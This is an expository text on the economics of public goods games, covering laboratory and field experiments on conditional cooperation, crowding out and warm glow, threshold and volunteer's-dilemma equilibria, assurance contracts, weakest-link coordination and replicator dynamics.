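More than a quarter of the subjects who had to fill in the tickets "cooperated" with a random number. Making the tickets optional reduced this share to 4.6 per cent, no more than the 5.4 per cent expected if people wrote random contributions. It also cut the share of conditional cooperators in the real game from 65.0 to 39.7 per cent. The share of people who gave a fixed positive amount rose from 1.7 to 19.0 per cent, so this type may seem rare in other studies partly because of how researchers ask the question.

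The two versions of the experiment give similar estimates of how many people really respond to their partner. Subtracting the placebo share from the share in the real game leaves 36.4 per cent when the tickets are required and 35.1 per cent when they are optional. These figures are rough, since someone who responds to a random number might also respond to a real partner for good reasons. Some of the drop with optional tickets may also be due to convenience, because a conditional answer took eleven tickets and a fixed contribution only one. But over a third of the subjects is still a substantial group, and their answers are hard to attribute to a wish to please the experimenter when the tickets are optional.

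The debate is not settled, but Hausladen and colleagues describe a mixture of confusion and social preferences as the widely accepted view. The experiments described here fit that view better than either explanation alone. Learning about payoffs speeds up the decline in contributions, and standard tables overstate conditional cooperation, but a sizeable minority of participants still responds to real people even when the experiment makes it easy not to.

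### High and low contributors in Honduras

Most of these subjects were university students. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran the linear game with 2,591 adults in 134 villages in western Honduras. They played in fixed, anonymous groups of five from the same village. In each of ten rounds, players received 12 lempiras, and the experimenters doubled all contributions and divided the total equally. Each lempira given therefore returned 0.4 to every player, as in the four-player example, but the larger group lowered κ to 0.375. The stakes were high for the region, since players took home between 98 and 290 lempiras and a typical rural income was about 50 a day.

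Average contributions fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. The experimenters did not announce the number of rounds, so players could not anticipate the last one, and this uncertainty can support cooperation. The number of players who gave nothing rose from 165 in the first round to 224 in the last, still less than a tenth of the total.

Individual players tended to keep contributing either a lot or a little. Of the 1,527 people who gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round, 69 per cent also did so in the last, compared with only 18 per cent of the 1,064 who began lower. Papamichalis and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with two hidden states, one with average contributions of 9.05 lempiras and the other with 4.09. From one round to the next, players had a 97.4 per cent chance of staying in the high state if they were in it, and a 99.1 per cent chance of staying in the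 low one. Over the nine steps between the first and last rounds, this implies a 79 per cent chance of never leaving the high state and a 92 per cent chance of never leaving the low one.

The study links these paths to a tipping point. A village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions if about 60 per cent of its players began by giving more than 5.75 lempiras. Villages well below that share rarely finished with high contributions. Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that early cooperation leads to more cooperation, and suggest encouraging well-connected villagers to contribute from the start.

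Part of their evidence suggests that the villages that finished high may simply have had more people who were generous throughout. Players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and players who gave more than that tended to give less. At a tipping point the opposite should happen, with low contributors falling further and high contributors rising. Most of the variation that the study could not explain was also between individuals rather than between villages.

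Estimates of how strongly the players influenced one another also differ. In one of the study's models, the group's average contribution in the previous round had almost no effect on what a player gave. In another, which uses the group's behaviour two rounds earlier to isolate the causal effect, a player gave about one lempira more for every extra lempira the others had given on average. Full matching would help explain why contributions fell so little, but its strength is uncertain given the gap between the two estimates.

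## Diminishing returns and partial provision

Selfish players provide nothing in the linear game. If returns diminish, they provide some of the good, because the first units can be worth more to a single player than they cost. Suppose that each of four players has 500 tokens and values a total contribution of G tokens at 20√G:

payoff = 500 − gᵢ + 20√G

The first 100 tokens are worth 200 to each player, and the next 100 only about 83.

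When the total is G, one more token adds about 10/√G to each player's benefit. This is the marginal per capita return, m, which now falls as the total grows. It equals the token's cost of 1 when G is 100. Any selfish player gains by giving more when the total is below 100, and any who is giving gains by giving less when it is above 100. The total is therefore 100 in every Nash equilibrium.

The efficient total is much larger. An extra token benefits all four players, so it brings the group 40/√G, which falls to 1 when G reaches 1,600. Samuelson's rule is that the sum of everyone's marginal benefits should equal the marginal cost. With N players, this gives an efficient total of 100N². In a follow-up to his 1954 paper, Samuelson traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

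If nobody gives, each player ends with 500 tokens. If each gives 25, the equilibrium amount, each ends with 675. If each gives 400, each ends with 900. Selfish players therefore gain 175 tokens out of a possible 400. As the total given rises from 100 to 1,600, m falls from 1 to 0.25, the range in which the linear game is a dilemma for four players. At a total of 625, m is 0.4, so a player considering one more token faces the same incentive as in the 20-token example.

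### Who pays

No choice is dominant in this game. If the other three players give T tokens in total, a selfish player's best reply is to give 100 − T, or nothing if T is 100 or more. Any set of contributions that totals 100 tokens is therefore an equilibrium. For example, one player may give all 100 and end with 600, while the other three free ride and end with 700 each. Givers and free riders can thus coexist even among identical selfish players, as they can in some evolving populations.

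If the players value the good differently, only the one who values it most contributes. Suppose their benefits are 20√G, 18√G, 16√G and 10√G. Each player alone would give 100, 81, 64 and 25 tokens respectively. Once the first player has given 100, another token is worth only 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the others, so they give nothing. Samuelson's rule would require a total of 1,024. The prediction that only one player contributes depends on there being no income effects, meaning that a player's willingness to pay for the good does not change with the number of tokens they have left.

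The order of moves can change who contributes. Suppose only the first two of these players take part, and the one whose benefit is 20√G makes a binding decision first. This player would gain 200 − 100 = 100 by giving 100 tokens, but gains 180 by giving nothing, because the other player then provides 81 tokens. The player who values the good more therefore free rides, and the total contribution falls from 100 to 81.

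### Reaching the equilibrium

Players who start away from the equilibrium do not always reach it. Suppose three identical players with benefits of 20√G have given nothing so far, and each chooses the best reply to what the others did last time. Each gives 100, for a total of 300. Each then sees that the others gave 200 and gives nothing. The total alternates between 0 and 300 for as long as they follow this rule.

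With three players, contributions move away from the equilibrium even when they start close to it. If all three give one token more than a third of 100, each sees two tokens too many from the others and next gives two tokens less than a third of 100. They then overshoot by four. With N players, the error changes direction and is multiplied by N − 1 each time, so two players keep alternating above and below the equilibrium by the same amount.

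Gradual adjustment solves the problem. If the three players start at zero and move only a quarter of the way towards their best reply each time, they give 25 each, then 31.25, then about 32.8, and approach 33.3. In general, N players who start with equal contributions settle if they move less than 2/N of the way each time, so larger groups need smaller steps. Taking turns also works, because once the first player gives 100, the other two see that the total is already 100 and nobody wants to change. The first player then bears the whole cost, whereas players who adjust gradually from equal starting points share it.

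### Income, transfers and taxes

Richer people are usually willing to pay more for a public good. Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) set out the standard theory for this case. It assumes that a person who becomes richer wants more of both the public good and private consumption.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and each values the outcome at x × G, where x is the number of tokens the player keeps and G is the number in the project. One more token in the project is then worth x/G kept tokens to that player. Selfish players give until x/G equals 1, so in equilibrium each gives 4 and keeps 16, and the project also holds 16. Samuelson's rule requires the four values of x/G to add up to 1, but here they add up to 4. The rule is met if each player gives 10, which raises x × G from 256 to 400. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary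 Provision* (2017) derive the same discrepancy for two households, whose marginal values add up to 2 instead of 1.

This game has only one equilibrium. In any equilibrium, givers keep exactly G tokens and free riders have at most G. If there were a second equilibrium with a smaller total, everyone who gave in the first would have to keep fewer tokens and so give more. The total would then be larger, which is a contradiction. The general proof follows the same outline. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian published it in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992) after two readers had independently told them that their 1986 proof was incorrect, though they preferred to call the earlier proof "unduly opaque rather than wrong".

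Now suppose that someone moves tokens from the first player to the second before the game begins.

| Tokens at the start | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 |
| 18, 22, 20, 20 | 2, 6, 4, 4 | 16 |
| 10, 30, 20, 20 | 0, 12.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 17.5 |

Moving two tokens from the first player to the second changes nothing the players care about, because the first gives two fewer, the second gives two more, and everyone still keeps 16. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved this for any number of people with any mixture of tastes. Each contributor's private spending depends only on prices and the total amount of the good, so adding up the contributors' budgets gives an equation in which income appears only as a combined total. The result requires that everyone affected was already contributing and that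 nobody loses more than they had been giving. Warr also warned that the result does not extend directly to several public goods.

Moving ten tokens breaks the second requirement because the first player was giving only 4 and can't give 10 less. That player stops contributing, and the total rises to 17.5. Reversing this transfer would make incomes equal but reduce the amount of the good. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list this among the surprises of the 1986 paper.

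Some transfers to the rich even benefit everyone. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe such a result by Cornes and Sandler. Suppose one player has 50 tokens and the other three have 20 each. Only the rich player gives, and the total is 25. If each of the others hands the rich player one token, the total rises to 26.5. Each poorer player's payoff then rises from 500 to 19 × 26.5 = 503.5, and the rich player gains more. But a poorer player who handed over a token alone would end with 484.5, so the three would have to act together.

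Taxes can fail in the same way as small transfers. If a government takes 2 tokens from each of the original four players and spends them on the good, each player cuts their gift from 4 to 2, and the total stays at 16. Economists call this crowding out, and it is complete here because a taxed token is a perfect substitute for one given voluntarily. The government can raise the total only by taxing people who give nothing, or by taxing the givers more than they were giving. A tax of 10 tokens each would produce the efficient total of 40.

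### Group size and the reasons for giving

Mancur Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of the efficient amount of a public good. The table shows whether this holds in both examples, for identical players with enough tokens to reach the efficient total.

| Players | Total with benefit 20√G | Efficient total | Total with payoff x × G | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 13.3 | 20 |
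| 4 | 100 | 1,600 | 16 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 40 | 100 | 160,000 | 19.5 | 400 |

Olson is right about the shortfall, and Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) also describe under-provision as particularly serious in large economies. In both examples, though, each member gives less while the group's total stays the same or rises slightly. John Chamberlin and Martin McGuire made this distinction in 1974, when they showed that the total can rise with group size. According to Faias and colleagues, that early literature was inconclusive about how group size affects efficiency.

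Members of larger groups are not worse off, either. With a benefit of 20√G and equal contributions, each member gains 150 tokens in a pair and 197.5 in a group of forty, although members of the larger group miss a much larger possible gain. If the good is rival, however, the equilibrium total falls as the group grows. When a total benefit of 80√G is split equally among N members, four players are in the same position as before, but the equilibrium total is 1,600/N², which is 400 tokens for a pair and one token for forty players. The efficient total is 1,600 for any group size. In this case Olson's claim holds for the total as well.

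The theory predicts too few contributors in large groups. In the game with payoff x × G, a player gives only if they have more tokens than the total contributed. If four players have 14, 18, 22 and 26 tokens, the three richest give and the total is 16.5. With forty players, ten at each income level, the total rises to 23.6 and only the ten richest give. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the share of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Yet large numbers of people support organisations such as the American Red Cross and National Public Radio.

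His answer was that people also value the act of giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called this private satisfaction a "warm glow". In the square-root game we can represent it by adding a term h(gᵢ), which rises with a player's own gift at a diminishing rate. A player now gives until

10/√G + h′(gᵢ) = 1

where h′ is the extra satisfaction from giving one more token. If the total becomes very large, the first term almost vanishes, but people still give for the second.

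Warm glow also makes crowding out incomplete. Suppose a government taxes every giver by 2 tokens, and they all respond by giving 2 fewer. The total and the first term stay the same, but h′ rises because everyone's own gift is smaller. The left side then exceeds 1, so people want to give a little more. Other private motives have similar effects. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) studies people who give partly to make up for damage they cause, for example by buying carbon offsets. With this motive, the average donation does not fall to zero as the economy grows.

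### Experiments with an equilibrium above zero

Testing these theories requires a different experiment from the usual linear one, where the equilibrium contribution is zero and a tax therefore has no voluntary gifts to crowd out. A zero equilibrium also makes mistakes hard to distinguish from generosity, because nobody can give less than nothing and every error raises the average. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Laury and Holt (2008) note that contributions in linear experiments persist after as many as 60 rounds, and ask whether remaining errors near zero explain this. They survey experiments that move the equilibrium to a point between zero and full contribution. Several early ones, including one by Claudia Keser in 1996, still found average contributions above the equilibrium, so errors near zero cannot fully explain the contributions. Few subjects in these studies chose exactly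 the equilibrium amount.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested crowding out using a game with diminishing returns. Students in groups of three each received seven tokens and a table of payoffs. In equilibrium each gives 3 tokens and earns 61 cents. If all give 6, each earns 109 cents, but a student who then switched to giving nothing would earn 210. Students played 20 rounds and changed groups every four rounds. For some students, Andreoni imposed a 2-token "tax" by removing the options of giving 0 or 1 and relabelling a contribution of 2 as zero. The equilibrium was still 3 tokens each, including the tax, so complete crowding out would leave the average total contribution unchanged.

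Untaxed students gave 2.78 tokens on average, slightly below the equilibrium. Taxed students gave 3.35, including the tax. The tax of 2 tokens raised the average by 0.57, so 71.5 per cent of it was crowded out. In the last round of each four-round game, when students had no further rounds with the same group, crowding out was 84 per cent.

Part of the increase may be mechanical, because taxed students could not give less than 2. About 9 per cent of untaxed choices were 0 and 7 per cent were 1. Raising all of these to 2 would add about 0.25 to the average, nearly half the difference. But taxed students also gave 4 tokens or more in 38.9 per cent of their choices, compared with 25.6 per cent for untaxed students, which a minimum contribution alone would not produce. Andreoni suggests that people were more willing to be generous because the tax limited how far others could exploit them. He ran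 two further versions to check whether the size or layout of the payoff table had caused the difference, and the averages were 3.35 and 3.50.

Crowding out appears to be much weaker outside the laboratory. Andreoni cites estimates of 5 to 28 per cent for charitable donations, including about 13 per cent for public radio. These figures are harder to interpret, because donations may depend on institutions as well as on donors' preferences. His experiment removed influences such as social pressure and sympathy for a particular cause, which could explain why its result was closer to the theory.

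Results for transfers between players are even closer to the prediction. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which groups faced an unexpected redistribution of income. Consistent with Warr's result, the redistribution did not affect the total contributed, whether it made incomes more or less equal. However, individuals changed their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

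Incomplete crowding out does not by itself show how important warm glow is. In *Why Do People Give*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) point out that a single measurement of crowding out is consistent with many different preferences. They therefore measured it at several levels of a charity's output. If people care about both the output and their own gift, crowding out should weaken as others give more, because the need for another contribution falls while the satisfaction of giving remains. Their results fit this pattern. But in a 2014 version of the study, they described warm glow in the experiment as weak and attributed most of the giving to altruism.

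## Thresholds and other games with several equilibria

With diminishing returns, a player who gives one token less loses only one token's worth of the good, whereas with a threshold the player can lose the whole good. A threshold therefore gives players a stronger reason to contribute when the outcome depends on them, but it also makes contributing risky. In the four-player project that pays out only if it receives all 80 tokens, a player who gives 20 tokens gains 12 if the other three do the same and loses all 20 if any of them gives less. Giving is worthwhile only if the player thinks there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance (20/32) that all the others will give everything. If the others decide independently, each of them must be about 85.5 per cent likely to do so.

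This project fails without every player's tokens, so nobody can free ride, and the players' only problem is to coordinate. Free riding becomes possible again when the project needs only some of the players.

### Three contributors out of five

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed a game in which each of N players either pays a fixed cost c or pays nothing. If at least M players pay, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. Suppose five players have 20 tokens each, paying costs all 20, and everyone receives 100 tokens if at least three pay. The table gives one player's payoff if payments are not refunded.

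| Others who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player keeps 20 tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Player pays 20 tokens | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A player is pivotal if their contribution decides whether the group gets the good. Here a player is pivotal when exactly two others pay, and is better off paying only in that case.

It is an equilibrium for exactly three players to pay, because a payer who stopped would fall from 100 tokens to 20, and a fourth payer would fall from 120 to 100. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to pay, since a lone payer would lose 20 tokens without securing the good. With any other number of payers, each payer could gain 20 tokens by stopping, without changing whether the good is provided. In general, an equilibrium has either exactly M payers or, if M is at least 2, none.

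The players earn 540 tokens in total when three pay, compared with 500 when all five pay and 100 when nobody does. Selfish players can therefore reach the efficient outcome, which they cannot do in the linear game. But the two free riders end with 120 tokens each and the payers with 100, so the players may disagree about which three should pay.

### The pivotal condition

Players who cannot talk, and whom nothing distinguishes, have no obvious way to choose a team. Each may instead pay with the same probability p. This is an equilibrium if paying and not paying are equally good, which requires the benefit times the chance of being pivotal to equal the cost:

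b × C × p^(M − 1) × (1 − p)^(N − M) = c

Here C is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from the other N − 1. In the example C is 6 and c/b is 0.2, so the condition is 6p²(1 − p)² = 0.2, which has the solutions p = 0.24 and p = 0.76. At p = 0.24, the group gets the good 9 per cent of the time and each player ends with about 25 tokens on average. At p = 0.76, the stable solution in standard evolutionary models, the group gets the good 91 per cent of the time and each player ends with about 95 tokens on average. That is less than the average of 108 when exactly three pay, because sometimes too few pay and sometimes too many.

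The chance of being pivotal is highest when p is (M − 1)/(N − 1). In the example, this value of p is one half, and the chance of being pivotal is 6/16 = 0.375. If c/b is above 0.375, no mixed equilibrium exists. Three players may still pay if the group can agree on which three, but otherwise nobody pays.

A higher threshold can make cooperation easier. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) shows that a player's highest possible chance of being pivotal is smallest for intermediate thresholds. In a group of five, it is 0.375 when three must contribute but 0.42 when two or four must. If c/b is 0.4, a group that needs three contributors therefore has no mixed equilibrium, while a group that needs four has one in which each player contributes with probability 0.82 and the group succeeds 77 per cent of the time. De Jaegher gives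 the example of predators that have to encircle their prey. Larger prey may need more hunters, but each hunter is then more likely to be pivotal.

Adding players while the threshold stays the same has the opposite effect. The table shows the better mixed equilibrium when the threshold is three contributors and c/b is 0.2.

| Players | Chance that each pays | Expected number of payers | Chance of success |
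|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Very many | Near 0 | 3.3 | 64% |

Nöldeke and Peña (2020) prove in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that, for any threshold above one, both the chance of success and each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium fall as the group grows. They regard this as confirming Olson's claim about large groups. Cooperation can also collapse entirely. For example, when six players must pay and c/b is 0.2, the mixed equilibrium exists in groups of up to 22, but in larger groups nobody pays.

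### The volunteer's dilemma

When several neighbours notice a power cut, one phone call is enough to report it, but each may hope that someone else will make it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this case, in which M is 1. The outcome in which nobody acts is no longer an equilibrium, because any player would gain by volunteering. In the pure equilibria, exactly one player volunteers.

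In the mixed equilibrium, each player volunteers with probability p. Volunteering changes the outcome only if nobody else volunteers, so its expected benefit, b(1 − p)^(N − 1), must equal its cost, c. The chance that nobody volunteers is then (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). With c/b = 0.2, this chance is 0.04 for two players, who each volunteer with probability 0.8, and about 0.17 for ten players, who each volunteer with probability of about 0.16. It approaches 0.2 as the group grows.

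In this equilibrium, the players gain nothing from being able to free ride. A volunteer is sure to get b − c, and waiting is equally good on average, so every player expects b − c whatever the size of the group. Diekmann connected the game to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used to explain why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency.

Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that the chance of nobody volunteering rises with the size of the group even when only one of the volunteers has to bear the cost. Experiments do not support this prediction. The chance that nobody volunteers is very sensitive to small departures from the equilibrium. If ten players each volunteered with probability 0.25 instead of 0.16, it would fall from 17 to 6 per cent.

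### Refunds and assurance contracts

A refund removes the risk of paying for a project that fails. Suppose the project that needs all 80 tokens returns everyone's tokens if it falls short. A player who gives 20 tokens then ends with 32 if everyone gives and 20 otherwise, while a player who keeps them always ends with 20. Giving therefore never leaves a player worse off than keeping. Assurance contracts apply this principle by having people pledge money that they owe only if the pledges reach a target, as in many crowdfunding campaigns.

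Refunds are less powerful when the project does not need everyone. In the five-player game, a player who pays when three others are already paying still loses 20 tokens. The pivotal condition changes because a payer now bears the cost only if the project succeeds:

b × (chance that exactly M − 1 others pay) = c × (chance that at least M − 1 others pay)

At c/b = 0.2, the refund barely changes the better mixed equilibrium, raising each player's probability of paying from 0.76 to 0.77, but it eliminates the worse one. Refunds help more when the cost is high. At c/b = 0.5, where no mixed equilibrium exists without refunds, each player pays with probability 0.54 and the group succeeds 57 per cent of the time. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to pay, and Palfrey and Rosenthal show that refunds can even add new pure equilibria in which the project fails. When three payers are needed, for example,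 a single payer who gets the money back has no reason to stop paying.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) studies a game in which players can contribute any amount. Suppose a street lamp costs 100 tokens and two neighbours each value it at 60. Any division of the cost in which neither pays more than 60 is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to give nothing, because neither would pay 100 alone.

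Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this second outcome by assuming that players avoid dominated choices, those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse:

1. Neither neighbour offers more than 60, because the lamp is not worth more than that to them.
2. Each therefore knows that an offer below 40 can never be enough. A slightly higher offer costs nothing if the project fails and brings a profit if the other has offered enough.
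3. Both offer at least 40. If the total is still below 100, either can profitably make up the difference.

They prove that, with refinements of this kind, the lamp is built whenever its total value exceeds its cost. The proof assumes the players know one another's valuations. Players who don't know these valuations may offer less and risk the project failing.

The result also depends on having only one lamp to buy. In one of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two players each value a first lamp at 1 and a second at 0.7. One lamp costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so buying both is efficient. But if the players raise 2.3 together, at least one gives more than 1. That player could give 1 less, lose only the second lamp and be 0.3 better off. This is the free-rider problem of goods with diminishing returns. Bagnoli and Lipman solve it by raising the money for one lamp at a time, so that each round has its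 own threshold.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger contract in 1998. An entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign, and earns a profit if enough do. When the project needs every player, signing is strictly better than refusing, because a signer gets the bonus if the project fails and a share in its benefits if it succeeds. When the project needs only three of five players, a player who expects three others to sign still does better by refusing.

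### Unequal players and uncertain thresholds

When players differ, even finding out whether cooperation is possible can be difficult. In *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, each player contributes their whole endowment or nothing. If the total contribution reaches a threshold, each player receives a fraction of it, and the fraction can differ between players.

Suppose the threshold is 12, everyone's fraction is 0.35, and there are ten players with 2 tokens and five with 5. Six of the poorer players can form a successful team, and so can three of the richer ones. No team can include both types, because a richer player recovers the 5 tokens only if the total is at least 14.3, and at that total a poorer player could withdraw 2 tokens and the project would still succeed.

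Deciding whether any successful equilibrium exists is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve the well-known problem of whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The task is easy if every player would get back at least their endowment when total contributions only just reach the threshold. Any group that reaches the threshold, but would fall short if any one member withdrew, is then an equilibrium.

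Players may also be unsure of the threshold. Suppose the five players know only that the project needs two, three or four payers, each with a probability of one third. If one, two or three others are paying, a further payer has a one-third chance of being pivotal. At a benefit of 100 tokens, that chance is worth 33, more than the cost of 20, so four players pay in the successful equilibrium, compared with three if they knew that the project needed exactly three. At a benefit of 50, the chance is worth only 17 and nobody pays, although three would pay if they knew that the threshold was three. Uncertainty can raise contributions to a valuable project and end them for a less valuable one. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* describes the same pattern. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that, for some distributions of the cost, even slight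 uncertainty leaves the good underprovided in every equilibrium.

### How players select an equilibrium

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion called risk dominance for choosing among equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, it selects the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either one. Suppose both players must pay 20 tokens for each to receive b. Such a player expects paying to bring b half the time, so paying is worthwhile if b is at least 40, which is also the total the two players pay.

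Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, find a similar condition for larger groups. In their model, players reconsider their choices one at a time. They usually make the best choice given what the others are doing but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lower their payoff more are rarer. If mistakes are rare overall, a group spends most of its time in a successful equilibrium only if the benefit to one player exceeds the total cost to all of them.

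In the five-player threshold game, success gives each player 100 tokens and the team pays 60 in total. If nobody is paying, two players must each make a mistake that loses them 20 tokens before a third finds it profitable to join. Breaking up a successful team takes a mistake that loses one member 80 tokens, so the group reaches success more easily than it loses it. In the four-player project that needs all 80 tokens, success gives each player only 32. Three players must each lose 20 tokens before the fourth gains by giving, but one mistake that loses a player 12 tokens is enough to make the others stop. The group therefore spends most of its time contributing nothing, even though success would give the four players a total of 128 tokens.

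This result describes groups that revise their choices many times, but Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme reached a related conclusion for rational players who choose once. In games with two players and two choices each, slight uncertainty about the payoffs makes them almost always play the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Myatt and Wallace use their model to ask when a group should create a threshold on purpose. A committee does this when it sets a quorum, discarding the decisions of poorly attended meetings to get more people to attend. In the square-root game, where four players each value a total of G tokens at 20√G, selfish players give 100 tokens in total, while the efficient total is 1,600. If an organiser discards the good whenever contributions fall short of 1,600, giving 400 tokens each becomes an equilibrium. But each player's benefit is then 800, half the total cost, so by Myatt and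 Wallace's condition the group would usually give nothing. The highest target that meets the condition is 400 tokens. With a target just below that, each player ends with about 800 tokens, compared with 675 with no target and 900 at the efficient total.

When players differ, the process does not always select those with the lowest contribution costs. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* (2008), Myatt and Wallace find that a player with a relatively high cost may become the volunteer if they are more "reliable". *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (2008) shows that adding one player can destabilise a successful team, which gives groups a reason to limit the number of possible contributors.

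### Threshold experiments

Groups in the laboratory often fail to reach a threshold that would benefit all of them, with typical success rates of about 40 to 60 per cent. The step return is the good's total value to the group divided by the amount the group must raise. If five players need 125 tokens and each values the good at 50, the step return is 250/125 = 2. People contribute more when the step return is higher, much as they do when the marginal per capita return is higher in the linear game. Experiments from 2021 found that people cooperate more when there is a threshold than when returns are constant.

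How often groups reach an equilibrium also depends on what happens to contributions above the threshold. Marks and Croson (1996), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, compared three rules. The experimenters either kept the surplus, returned it in proportion to what people had given, or spent it on more of the good. Groups reached an equilibrium significantly more often when the experimenters kept the surplus, even though keeping or returning it leads to the same efficient outcomes in Bagnoli and Lipman's theory. A likely explanation is that people aim more carefully at the exact threshold when they lose every token above it.

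### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

How much of a public good is provided sometimes depends on a single contribution rather than the total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two such cases in 1983. A best-shot good depends on the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a cure and only the best result matters. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest, as when each family on an island maintains part of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

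Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the good is best-shot, so only the largest contribution counts. Everyone receives 1.6 tokens for each token in that contribution, so a player gains a net 0.6 tokens from each token given if nobody else gives. In each pure equilibrium, one player gives all 20 tokens and ends with 32, while the other three give nothing and end with 52 each. As in the volunteer's dilemma, the players have to settle who will contribute.

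With a weakest-link good, no player wants to give more than the lowest contributor, because the extra tokens have no effect, or less, because a player who withholds a token keeps 1 but loses 1.6. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to give the same amount, from zero, where each player ends with 20 tokens, to 20, where each ends with 32. All four players prefer the highest equilibrium, but a player who gives 20 tokens loses them all if one other player gives nothing.

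*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment with a game of this kind. Subjects chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A subject who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Subjects played ten rounds in groups of 14 to 16 and saw the lowest choice after each round. In the first round, 33 of the 107 subjects chose 7 and only two chose 1. In the tenth, 77 chose 1. When subjects played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best equilibrium.

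Group size matters so much because the chance that everyone chooses 7 falls as the group grows. Suppose each of the others chooses 7 with probability 0.95 and 1 otherwise. In a pair, a subject who chooses 7 earns $1.24 on average. In a group of 16, the chance that all 15 others choose 7 is only 46 per cent, and the same choice earns about 66 cents on average, less than the 70 cents guaranteed by choosing 1. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the results to strategic uncertainty, meaning players' doubts about what others will do. He argues that traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium cannot explain the collapse, because the equilibria the groups abandoned were as strict as the one they reached.

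## Evolutionary stability

A behaviour can become common without anyone reasoning about equilibria. People may copy neighbours who earn more, and microbes with higher payoffs may leave more offspring. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory in the 1970s to study which behaviours last under such processes. A population state is evolutionarily stable if the population returns to it after a small change in how many members follow each strategy.

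### The replicator equation

In the standard model, a very large population forms groups of N at random. Each member either contributes a fixed amount or contributes nothing, and nobody reciprocates or punishes. The strategy that earns more on average gains imitators or offspring. If x is the share of contributors, the replicator equation gives its rate of change:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × g(x)

Here g(x) is the average payoff of contributors minus that of free riders. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves the same way, because few people then meet anyone different to copy.

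In the four-player example, giving all 20 tokens always earns 12 less than giving none, so g(x) is −12 for every x. The share of contributors therefore falls towards zero from any starting point below 100 per cent.

With other benefit curves, g(x) depends on x, because x determines how many contributors a player is likely to have in their group. Let dₖ be what a player gains by contributing instead of free riding when k of the others contribute. Then

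g(x) = Σ C(N − 1, k) × xᵏ × (1 − x)^(N − 1 − k) × dₖ

where the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1, and C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N − 1.

### Signs of the gains

In large groups it can be impossible to solve g(x) = 0 with a formula. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, prove that the signs of the gains d₀, d₁ and so on often reveal the outcome without one:

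1. Universal free riding is stable if and only if the first non-zero gain is negative.
2. Universal contribution is stable if and only if the last non-zero gain is positive.
3. The number of mixed states in which the population can rest equals the number of sign changes in the sequence, or is smaller by an even number.

When contributors are rare, a player's group usually contains no other contributors, so d₀ determines whether contributing raises the player's payoff. When nearly everyone contributes, the last gain determines this. In between, g(x) is a weighted average of all the gains, and the weight shifts from the early gains to the later ones as x rises. As a result, g(x) cannot change sign more often than the sequence of gains does. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, had already noted that the number of sign changes limits the number of mixed states.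 The more exact result comes from the theory of Bernstein polynomials, since g(x) is one.

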